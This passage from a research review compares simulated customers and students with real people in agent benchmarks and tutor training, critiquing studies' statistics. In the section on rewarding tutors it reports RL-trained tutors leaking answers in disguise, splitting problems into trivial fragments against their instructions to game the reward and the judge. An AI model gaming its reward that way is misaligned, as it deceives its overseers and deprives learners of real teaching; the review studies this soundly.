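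Some of this disagreement comes from the wording of the survey. Respondents could answer that the task had not been completed because of a policy, which the agent had clearly explained. Of the conversations with this answer, 81% had passed the check, which was the correct result if the policy did forbid the request. Counting them as unsuccessful makes the program look worse than it is.

It is also unclear whether the program or the participant was right in the other cases. The program can reject valid solutions. It searches for specific text, so if a task asks for the total of two refunds, an agent that correctly states each refund but doesn't add them up could fail. But participants couldn't see the database, so a participant who was told that the exchange had gone through would probably report a success even if the agent had exchanged the wrong item. A real customer would find out when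 the parcel arrived. Resolving these cases would require reading the disputed conversations alongside the database records.

It isn't clear that a language model can replace the participants as raters either. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey about the same conversations. Compared with the participants, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. An agent trained on these ratings could be rewarded highly for sounding natural while the people talking to it found it robotic.

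### The same 18 tasks with people in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks and a broader range of people. They used only the online shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and first varied just the model that played the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They caution that the newer models may have seen the benchmark's tasks during training, which would make them unusually good at playing the customer.

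The researchers then recruited about 40 people for each of several groups. The US groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, each split into three age bands. The other groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four shop tasks, and the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the US participants.

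On the same tasks, the agent succeeded about five points less often with real customers (45.2%) than with simulated ones (50.0%). The simulators' higher rates of 67% to 76% came from different tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the 45.2%. The researchers chose 18 of the 115 tasks for the human study to cover every level of difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks the agent had never completed, three it had completed once, and so on up to three it had completed all five times. This selection fixed the success rate with the simulator at 50.0% on these 18 tasks.

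The calibration error was much larger, at 15.1 points. With real people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of five simulated runs (60%). Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated users underestimates the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

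### How much of the error five runs can produce

Sorting tasks by difficulty from only five runs each may have created part of this pattern. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time with the simulator, it will fail all five runs about one time in three (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task will be labelled 0%. Luck will therefore put some tasks in the 0% group and others in the 100% group. When the tasks are tried again, the 0% group will tend to do better and the 100% group worse, even if the new customers behave exactly like the old ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

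A simple calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose that, before any runs, a task's true success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. After k successes in five runs, the expected success rate in a new run is (k + 1)/7. The table applies this formula to running the same simulator on the same tasks again.

| Success in the first five runs | Expected success in new runs | Gap |
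|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| 100% | 86% | 14 points |

The average gap is 8.6 points, so the simulator would appear miscalibrated even when compared with itself. With only three tasks at each level, chance in the choice of tasks raises the expected gap to about 11 points. These figures depend on the actual distribution of task difficulty. If most tasks are almost always or almost never solved, five runs sort them more reliably and the artificial gap shrinks.

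Seshadri and colleagues measured 15.1 points for all US participants and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The lower figure is about what this calculation gives for a faultless simulator. Simulator faults probably account for part of the overall figure. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the "0%" tasks, compared with the 14% expected from the table, and 39.0% of the time on the "60%" tasks, compared with an expected 57%. But each comparison is based on three tasks.

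Another of their experiments supports the doubt. They told the simulated customer to use polite phrases only once or twice per conversation, ran the tasks five more times, and found that 11 of the 18 had moved to a different level of difficulty. They took this as evidence that difficulty estimates are sensitive to how the simulator behaves. But on the assumption used in the table, about 11 of the 18 tasks would change level if someone repeated the five runs with the original instructions. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90.

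The researchers could easily have fixed this by running the simulator again after choosing the tasks and comparing people with the new results. The new simulated average would probably have been a little above 50%, because GPT-4o's typical success rate over all the shop tasks was 67.8% and success rates on the hardest tasks would have risen most. The gap with people would then be somewhat larger than five points overall, and the calibration error smaller.

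### Which customers the simulator resembles

Regression to the mean can't explain differences between groups of people, because every group had the same 18 tasks and the same agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant (p < 0.001) after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It widened with age, and among participants aged 55 and over the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people.

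The simulator's 50.0% is almost exactly right for one group and more than ten points too high for the other. Calibration error followed the same pattern, at 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, because it recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second. One clue to what went wrong is that the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method, in 39.0% of cases with African American participants, against 25.2% with White participants.

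Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, compared with 49.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues tried two instructions to the simulator, and neither reliably reduced the calibration error. When they gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a home city (Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos), the error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. When they told it to limit polite phrases, the error fell by 4.9 points for African American participants and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In both cases, they reassigned tasks to difficulty levels after the new runs, so some of these changes probably come from the same reshuffling as before.

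### Paid people playing scripted customers

In both experiments, the "real customers" were participants following a brief. They had no air purifier to return and no money at stake. A participant may give up sooner than someone who wants a refund, or put up with an irritating agent because they are paid for their time.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers and judged who was at fault. With people, the customer was at fault in 62.2% of failures and the agent in 24.5%. With simulated customers, the agent was at fault in 48.9% and the customer in 40.0%. They point out that a developer who studies only simulated failures will look for the agent's execution mistakes and miss the misunderstandings that happen in real conversations. Some of the participants' faults, however, were presumably departures from their script, which genuine customers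 don't have. If a participant forgets to mention the condition about the thermostat, the program records a failure, but a genuine customer who doesn't mention a condition may not have one. Part of the gap between people and simulators may therefore reflect how well each follows a script, which language models are good at.

The two studies handled careless participants differently, which affects the gap in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. One of the researchers also judged 51 conversations by hand, and the screen rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. This screening probably removes some of the confused or impatient behaviour that makes people difficult customers, so the agent's 63.6% may be too high for unscreened participants.

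Each study also tested people with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues ran five of their simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators kept roughly the same order of likeness to people, but no person talked to that agent. The experiments show that simulated success rates differ from real ones by an amount that varies with the model, the task and the customer. They don't show whether a simulator would rank two agents in the same order as people would, or whether an agent's gain from training would hold with real customers. Dou and colleagues' SimulatorArena did compare assistants, but in mathematics tutoring and document writing, where no program checks a database. A developer who needs only the success rate can correct the simulated score with a sample of human conversations.

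### Genuine customers

Companies have records of real customer conversations that academic researchers lack, but few have published a comparison with simulated ones. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent in live use, acknowledges that its simulator has not yet been compared with real customers on behaviour, conversation length or types of failure.

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the next action of real online shoppers with their own money at stake, using 31,865 sessions containing 230,965 actions. Models given only instructions were right 11.86% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on real shopping records was right 17.26% of the time. At predicting whether the shopper bought something, the fine-tuned model scored 33.86% on a measure that balances missed purchases against falsely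 predicted ones, about 14 points more than the models without that training. These results are poor, but a simulator doesn't need to pass so strict a test, because it can be wrong about nearly every individual shopper and still produce the right proportion of purchases. The shoppers were also not talking to an agent, so the study has no conversation outcome to compare.

The most direct evidence comes from the digital bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated conversations for four versions of an agent that helps customers in Brazil with bank card delivery. Each version had 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones. A language model checked all of them for the same five failures, and the versions' failure scores in simulation correlated strongly with their scores in live use. Unlike the two τ-bench studies, this comparison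 includes several agents and customers with real problems.

With only four versions to rank, however, even a simulator that carried no information would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right. Two of the five checks are about how concise the agent is, which depends more on the agent than on the customer. The researchers also set up the simulator with thousands of earlier conversations between customers and these same four versions, so a new version that behaves differently would be a harder test. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

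Alcobaça and colleagues then tried 29 configurations of a broader card-support agent, built on openly available language models, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one to replace the model in use. In a live test with customers, the share of sessions completed without the customer asking for a human was 8.82 percentage points higher with the new configuration than with the model in use, with no statistically significant change in customer satisfaction. They had also used simulation to help develop the broader agent. In an earlier live test against the card-delivery agent, its share of sessions completed without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher, and its satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 36.69 points higher.

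The gain of 8.82 points is good evidence that an agent chosen in simulation can do better with real people. It is weaker evidence that the simulator ranked the configurations correctly, because the live test included only the winner and the model already in use. Some of the rejected configurations might have done better with customers. The earlier test doesn't isolate the simulator's contribution, because the new agent had a wider range of abilities and the bank had no version developed without simulation to compare it with.

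## Simulated students compared with real learners, and tutors trained on them

A developer can write a simulated customer's request into a brief, but a simulated student also needs gaps in its knowledge. It has to make the mistakes a real learner would make and improve after an explanation only as much as that learner would. If the simulator can already answer correctly, the tutor practises on a student who needs no help. Good and bad teaching get the same reward if the simulated student improves after any explanation.

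Language models are hard to use as simulated students because they are more capable than most of the students they imitate. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong general-purpose models with no special instructions outscored the average student at every school grade. Telling the models to answer at a particular grade level changed their scores, but no combination of model and instructions matched average students across both subjects and all grades. Weaker models sometimes came close to average students' scores by chance.

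Yang and colleagues, who built StudentSim, say that a model's training in reasoning and helpfulness overrides the description of a struggling learner, a problem they call the "competence paradox." According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated student is valid only if its developer states explicitly what the learner knows and how teaching changes that knowledge.

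### Tracking what a student knows

Education researchers had models of this kind, called knowledge tracing, decades before anyone used a language model to simulate a student. Knowledge tracing estimates a student's skills from a record of right and wrong answers. The classic version treats each skill as either mastered or not, and uses four probabilities: that the student had the skill at the start, that they learn it on any given attempt, that they answer wrongly despite having it, and that they guess correctly without it.

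Suppose the model puts a student's chance of having mastered fractions at 40%, with a 20% chance of learning at each attempt, a 10% chance of slipping and a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If the student answers a question correctly, they either knew the answer (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or guessed it (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), so the estimate of mastery rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. Adding the chance that they learned from the attempt makes it 80%. After a wrong answer, the same calculation gives 26%.

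This model fits real answer records well, but it can't hold a conversation and doesn't take the tutor's words as input. The student in the example has the same 20% chance of learning if the tutor explains fractions well, badly or not at all. A role-play simulator can respond to an explanation, but its responses aren't tied to a measured level of knowledge. Some newer knowledge-tracing models are language models that take in the whole tutoring conversation, including the tutor's messages, though they still output the probability that the student will answer correctly rather than the student's reply.

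### What real students wrote next

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* tests simulators on chat records from Eedi, a learning platform where trained human tutors help middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics problems. The researchers gave each simulator a real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the student's next message, and compared it with the student's actual message. They fine-tuned some simulators on 1,147 conversations and tested all of them on another 382.

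| Simulator | Same kind of reply | Same correctness | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, instructions only | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Role-play, with a summary of the real student's behaviour | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained further to score well on the study's measures | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

The kinds of reply include answering a mathematics question, asking for information and going off topic. The last column covers only the turns in which the real student got something wrong. The role-play simulator (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) made the same mistake in about one in 45 of those turns. Even when given a summary of the conversation it was meant to reproduce, it did so in fewer than one in five.

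On correctness, role-play looks better than fine-tuning, but according to the paper this is because the role-play simulators mostly gave right answers, as did the real students. The simulators also asked for information more often than real students, and made fewer simple acknowledgements and off-topic remarks. For training tutors, a simulator being right too often matters more than its failure to predict individual mistakes, because it gives the tutor too little practice with confused students.

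The researchers also used knowledge tracing to measure how much each reply shifted the estimate of the student's skills. They sorted the shifts into five equal-sized groups and scored how close the simulated reply's group was to the real reply's, with 1 as a perfect match. The fine-tuned simulators scored about 0.88 and the plain role-play simulator 0.81. Always guessing the middle group would score about 0.70, so both kinds of simulator did better than chance, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

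Three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics checked 190 of the turns without knowing which simulator wrote each reply. Their results were similar. They judged that the role-play simulator made the same mistake as the real student in 4.1% of cases, and the best fine-tuned simulator in 6.1%. Nobody knows the highest rate a simulator could reach, since a real student might make a different mistake on another day.

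Fine-tuned simulators came closer to real students' style than role-play simulators did, but their messages were too short. Real students averaged 4.11 words per message, a role-play simulator with a sample conversation to imitate averaged 10.89, and the best fine-tuned simulator averaged 2.28. When a tutor invited a student to enter their answer, the student wrote "yes", while a role-play simulator thanked the tutor and announced which option it would enter. Some real students were brief, some wordy and some consistently helpless, but the simulators wrote in much the same way whichever student they were imitating, so a tutor trained with one would encounter little variety.

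The test is also easier than tutor training in two ways. At every turn, the simulator continues from what the real student wrote, so its errors never accumulate. The tutor in the records is a person, so the results are weak evidence of how well the simulator would predict a student's reaction to an AI tutor with unusual habits.

Teachers who talk to a simulated student can notice problems that comparing single replies would miss. *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of teachers who had tutored language models playing students. In Yang and colleagues' summary, the teachers found these students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language, and inconsistent between turns. Excessive attention is probably the most serious of these problems for training, because a tutor whose student reads every word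 has no reason to keep its explanations short or to check that the student is following.

### Rewarding a tutor when the simulated student succeeds

Two studies from 2025 nevertheless trained tutors on predicted or simulated student success. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* used a knowledge-tracing model that takes a conversation as input. According to Yang and colleagues, this model scores each candidate tutor message by the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, and a language model scores the message against a teaching rubric. The tutor is then trained on pairs of candidate messages with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring message in each pair more probable relative to the other.

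No conversation takes place during this training, which makes it cheap. It also means that the tutor learns to write a good next message rather than to plan a lesson. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues make this criticism of single-turn methods in general, and trained their own tutor on complete conversations with a simulated student. Written as a formula, their reward for a conversation is:

R = (share of the student's attempts that are correct) − λ × (1 if any verdict on the teaching is negative, otherwise 0)

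Here λ is the size of the penalty. The judge, a language model, checks each conversation twice for leaked answers and twice for unhelpful teaching.

The penalty for leaking an answer has to outweigh what the tutor gains when the student repeats it. Suppose careful hints lead the student to the right answer in 60% of attempts, while leaking the answer always does. With no penalty (λ = 0), leaking earns 1.0 and hinting earns 0.6. If the judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly objects to 10% of honest lessons, leaking earns 1 − 0.9λ on average and hinting earns 0.6 − 0.1λ, so hinting earns more once λ is above 0.5. If the tutor learns to disguise its leaks so that the judge catches only half of them, λ has to be above 1.

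Tutors with a low penalty sometimes leaked answers in disguise, breaking a problem into fragments as small as "2+3=?" that left the student nothing to work out, even though their instructions told them not to give the solution away. Raising the penalty generally reduced leaking, but not steadily. The tutor leaked the answer in 10.6% of test conversations at a penalty of λ = 0.75, 18.4% at λ = 1 and 15.1% at λ = 1.25. A different language model from the one used in training judged the leaks in these tests, which guards against a tutor that has only learned to exploit the training judge.

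Training still improved the tutor when the penalty was applied. Before training, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 11.3 percentage points and leaked the answer in 29.3% of conversations. After training with the strongest penalty, λ = 1.5, it raised the success rate by 21.2 points and leaked the answer in 5.4% of conversations. A tutor rewarded only for the judge's approval raised the success rate by just 7.6 points. Rewarding student success therefore taught the tutor more than rewarding the judge's approval alone did, at least about helping this particular student.

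That student was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers used only problems that it solves in 1% to 60% of attempts on its own, so it didn't have to fake gaps in its ability. This avoids part of the competence paradox, but a small language model may fail a problem for reasons that have little to do with why a 12-year-old fails it. The plain role-play simulator in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, one of the weakest in that study, used nearly the same instructions as this student. That simulator ran on a different model, though, so its scores don't apply directly to this student.

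Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained with only one student model, which may not reflect the diversity of real learners, and that they did not validate the tutor with real students. They add that their reward includes no delayed test of learning and call for user testing before anyone deploys such a tutor. In the knowledge-tracing study, the reward comes from a model's predictions rather than from students' answers to the trained tutor. Three of that study's researchers also worked on *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, which recommends comparing any educational AI tool with an alternative in a randomized test with real students before widespread use.

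### StudentSim's two measures

Yang and colleagues tried to build a simulator that has a measured level of knowledge and responds to teaching. They trained a separate version for each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. They then measured two things on records held out of training.

Fidelity measures how well the simulator matches what the learner did unaided. In chess, it is the share of positions in which the simulator makes the player's actual move. In mathematics, it is the share of problems in which the simulator picks the student's actual answer from a list that also includes other students' common answers. In English, it is how closely the simulator's essays match the learner's in the rate and types of errors.

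Guidance responsiveness measures whether the simulator corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's comment. In chess, this means switching to the move that a chess engine, which plays far better than people, ranks highest. In the other two domains, it means giving the correct answer or the teacher's correction.

| Domain and measure | Comparison model | GPT-5.4 playing the learner | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
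| Chess, fidelity | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Chess, responsiveness | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English, fidelity | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| English, responsiveness | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, fidelity | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, responsiveness | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The comparison model in chess is Maia2, which predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. In the other two domains, it is the small language model that StudentSim started from. The expected contrast is clearest in chess, where Maia2 predicts players' moves fairly well but can't read advice, while GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, follows advice but plays unlike the person it is imitating.

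The gap in chess fidelity between StudentSim and GPT-5.4 is partly due to their different inputs. StudentSim's input included Maia2's five most likely moves, with their probabilities. Yang and colleagues left this list out of GPT-5.4's input so that its score would reflect its own model of the player. StudentSim's own contribution is therefore closer to its six-point lead over Maia2. That lead is still a solid result, because it comes from 5,000 new positions for each player.

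StudentSim's fidelity score of 0.64 in mathematics is weak. The students' recorded answers were correct in 70.6% of the test problems, so a program that always chose the correct answer would score 0.71. StudentSim may still be better at reproducing wrong answers, but the overall score doesn't show it.

### Responsive to guidance, but as responsive as a real learner?

A deeper problem with responsiveness is that it compares the simulator with the correct answer rather than with what the learner did after the same advice. A simulated student that accepted every correction at once would score 1.0, though no real student learns like that. Nobody knows what the 30 chess players would have scored. If real players corrected their move after 60% of such comments, GPT-5.4's 0.72 would be more realistic than StudentSim's 0.91.

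The chess and mathematics records contain no tutoring, so they could not have settled this. Language models wrote the tutors' comments in those two domains, while the English comments came from real teachers' corrections. StudentSim learned from these comments to respond to guidance with the correct answer. Its chess responsiveness was 0.17 before it was trained on any guided examples, and rose to 0.83 when they made up 2.5% of the training examples.

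The simulator improves more after some kinds of tutoring than others. It found the best move in 99.6% of cases when the tutor explained the mistake and stated the correction, and in 76.5% when the tutor only asked leading questions. But every comment in the test steers towards the right answer, so the test can't show whether the simulator would improve just as readily after a confusing or mistaken explanation, which tutors in training often give.

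Yang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that training needs a signal of whether guidance led the student to the intended answer, and that education researchers also assess learners by how they perform with help. They accept that controlled studies with real students would be needed to find out how individuals respond to the same guidance.

The mathematics score for responsiveness should also be read with caution. On a sample of 315 test problems, the same trained simulator scored 0.565 in one run and 0.952 in another. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rounding in low-precision arithmetic, which can flip close decisions, and report that the average over the full set of 879 problems is stable. But if the flips were independent, they would move the average of 315 problems by a few hundredths, not by 0.39, so some shared cause probably affected many problems at once.

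### A chess tutor trained with StudentSim

Yang and colleagues then used the simulator to train a tutor. Each training example began with a real player's bad move. The tutor wrote a comment, the simulated player chose a new move, and the chess engine measured how much better the new move was. Chess was convenient because the engine's score for a move doesn't depend on the simulator or the tutor's wording. The tutor trained with the general version of StudentSim, which had not yet been adapted to a particular learner, so the experiment doesn't test whether imitating individuals helps.

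The researchers compared three tutors with the same starting point. One had no reinforcement learning. Another trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and its reward was the improvement in the move. The third trained with StudentSim, and its reward was:

R = tanh(improvement / 500) × style × accuracy

The improvement is measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the tanh function limits its influence, so a gain of 100 centipawns scores 0.20, 500 scores 0.76 and 1,500 scores almost 1. The other two terms range from 0 to 1. Style is close to 1 if the comment teaches by asking questions (the Socratic style) and falls to 0.14 if it clearly doesn't. Accuracy falls as the comment seems more likely to misdescribe the board, for example by naming a piece that isn't there. A comment that improves the move by 500 centipawns therefore scores 0.76 if it is Socratic and accurate, but only about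 0.10 if it is accurate and clearly not Socratic.

Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' comments on 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written them. They produced 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor's training | Comments with no seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
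| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim, with style and accuracy terms | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutors differed only in their reward, so the comparison isolates the reward, as Yang and colleagues say. But it doesn't establish their claim that the gains on all three ratings "follow from a single trained student simulator". The StudentSim reward differed from the GPT-5.4 reward in three ways at once, including two extra terms, and the largest gains were on the two qualities that these terms rewarded. One term penalized factual errors about the board, and the tutor made fewer of them. The other rewarded Socratic comments, and the raters scored the comments for a student who prefers that style.

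Leaked answers may also explain part of the difference. When a comment stated the correction, GPT-5.4, as the simulated student, found the best move 96.5% of the time. The tutor trained with it could therefore earn a high reward by naming the move, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. That would fit the fall in its score from 2.80 to 2.42 for a student who prefers questions, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often either tutor gave the move away.

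The StudentSim tutor's gain was small on general quality of guidance, the rating least directly tied to the extra terms. It scored 0.23 points higher than the GPT-5.4 tutor and 0.32 higher than the untrained one. Among the three highest-rated chess players, its lead over the untrained tutor was only 0.14 points.

Yang and colleagues argue that the extra terms belong to the simulator, because they are small classifiers that use StudentSim's internal representation of the comment, and GPT-5.4 doesn't expose its own. That access is a practical advantage. But the researchers trained the style classifier to copy a simple program that recognizes styles from word frequencies, and the accuracy classifier on verdicts from a chess-rules program and from GPT-5.4. They could have used those sources to score the comments of the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. Adding that condition and one that used StudentSim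 without the two terms would show how much of the gain comes from the simulated student.

The other two tutors' accuracy ratings, 71.6% and 75.7%, are too close to rank them, since they differ by three comments out of 74. The StudentSim tutor's lead over the untrained tutor is larger, at 11 comments, and also appears among the strongest players, so it is probably real. But the raters judged the advice as experts, and no learner received it and then kept playing. Yang and colleagues leave whether players improve to a future study of the tutor in live use.

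## Assistants trained on different simulators, then tested with people

The chess study changed the simulated student and the reward together, so it couldn't isolate the simulator's effect. A cleaner design changes only the simulator the agent trains on. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) made this comparison in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. The simulator strongly affected which strategy a dialogue system learned and how well that strategy worked. A strategy trained on a crude simulator could do well with that simulator and fail with a more sophisticated one, so the researchers doubted the common practice of training and testing on the same simulator.

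In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), Shi and colleagues built six simulators, which differed in how they planned the customer's next move and how they put it into words. They trained a dialogue system on each and had people talk to the trained systems. Systems of that period usually chose from a short list of moves, such as asking about the price range or offering a restaurant, so a simulator only had to respond sensibly to those. A language model can write anything, so it has many more ways to succeed with a simulator and fail with a person.

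### The same assistant with four simulated users

Suh and colleagues ran this experiment with language models. In their main comparison, every assistant started as the same small open model from Alibaba, with three billion weights, and was trained with the same algorithm and judges. The simulators all ran on a 14-billion-weight model from the same family.

The conversations were based on everyday requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. The researchers had a language model summarize what each person had wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. Only the simulator received this summary. The simulator and the assistant then talked for up to five turns each.

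Three of the four simulators used role-play. The basic one wrote all of the user's messages, under instructions to be vague at first, avoid detail and make occasional mistakes. The seeded one opened with a real person's first message and improvised the rest. The persona one also opened with a real message, and it drew a personality for each conversation, such as an impatient user who wants quick answers. The fourth simulator opened with a real first message too, but for this one the researchers fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat.

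After each conversation, two other language models rated the assistant from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward. These judges could see the summary of what the user wanted, so they could assess whether the assistant had met the need. Unlike on τ-bench, no program checked the result, so an assistant could raise its reward either by becoming more useful or by learning what the judges liked.

### What 283 people preferred

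The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they picked from a list. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which gave at least 450 choices per pair.

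| Comparison | How often people preferred the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on basic role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against trained on basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training on basic role-play produced no improvement that people could detect, although the assistant's reward rose a lot during training. A small gain is still possible, since the interval extends to a win rate of about 55%. Training on the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but clear improvement. Participants described that assistant's replies as more personal and attentive to context, although some found them too long. They often called the replies of the assistant trained on role-play stiff and full of bullet points.

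This is the most direct evidence so far that the choice of simulator affects what real people get from the trained agent. However, the human study compared the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator only with one trained on the basic role-play simulator, which was the weakest of the three on a separate benchmark. The basic simulator is not fine-tuned and also writes its own opening message, so some of the 57.3% could come from practising on real opening messages rather than from fine-tuning. A comparison with the seeded simulator would have separated the two effects, but the human study did not include an assistant trained on it.

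The study also tested individual replies more than whole conversations. Participants always continued from the reply they preferred, so a rejected reply could not affect later turns, and each assistant was continuing a conversation that the other had partly written. In normal use, an assistant's mistakes stay in the conversation. The advantage of the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator tended to grow in later turns, and it might have grown more if each assistant had held its own conversation. It might also have shrunk, since people who see two replies together notice differences in style that someone using a single assistant would not.

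### Where the simulator mattered

Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark built from WildChat conversations that they kept out of training. Each assistant reads a real conversation up to the person's last message and writes one reply. Three language models that were not judges during training check the reply against a list of requirements specific to that conversation, about 11 on average. One assistant beats another on a conversation if its reply meets more requirements.

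| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with a real first message and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same, on a newer model with 32 billion weights | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, on a model with 32 billion weights | 75.0% | 64.8% |

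The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained on the seeded simulator 60.0% of the time. Both simulators open with real messages, so this gap reflects fine-tuning. Where the table and the human study overlap, they rank the assistants in the same order.

The benchmark probably somewhat favours the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, because the benchmark's conversations come from the same website as the simulator's training data. The people in the human study came from elsewhere and still preferred that assistant, so familiarity with WildChat's users can't fully explain its advantage.

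The size of the gap depended on the task. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained on basic role-play, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues think success in those subjects depends mostly on the assistant's problem-solving ability, which practice with users does little to change. They chose writing for the human study because it suits most people and avoids private information, but writing is also where the simulator matters most, so the 58.1% may be higher than a mixture of everyday tasks would give.

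Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The benchmark results are somewhat reassuring because all three assistants trained on fine-tuned simulators of different sizes outscored all five trained on role-play simulators, which would rarely happen by chance. The three met between 60.7% and 64.8% of the requirements, and the five met between 53.6% and 59.2%.

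### Better instructions and bigger models

Real opening messages and personas closed about half the gap between basic role-play and fine-tuning on the benchmark. This is useful to developers who have a few real first messages but no full conversations to train on. But instructions can also make a simulator worse. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new persona for GPT-5-mini based on their own findings about how real customers behave, and tested it on 50 customer-service tasks. Some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall index of likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They call this a small initial experiment, but it shows why a developer who corrects one habit should measure the others again.

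Replacing the persona simulator's model with a newer one didn't produce a better assistant. The assistant trained on the newer 14-billion-parameter model won 48.2% of the time against the assistant trained on the original persona simulator, and the one trained on the 32-billion-parameter model won 52.3%. Neither rate differs significantly from 50%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a person.

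Making the fine-tuned simulator larger improved the assistant trained with it, but unevenly. Going from 7 to 14 billion weights made almost no difference to the assistant, which won 51.9% of comparisons with its predecessor. Going from 14 to 32 billion gave a win rate of 56.8%. The simulators' predictions of real users' next words improved more in the first step, where perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model is about the next word, fell from 4.85 to 4.22. It fell only to 4.01 in the second. With three simulators and one assistant each, this mismatch could be chance, but the results don't support using perplexity to predict how good a training partner a simulator will be.

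### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

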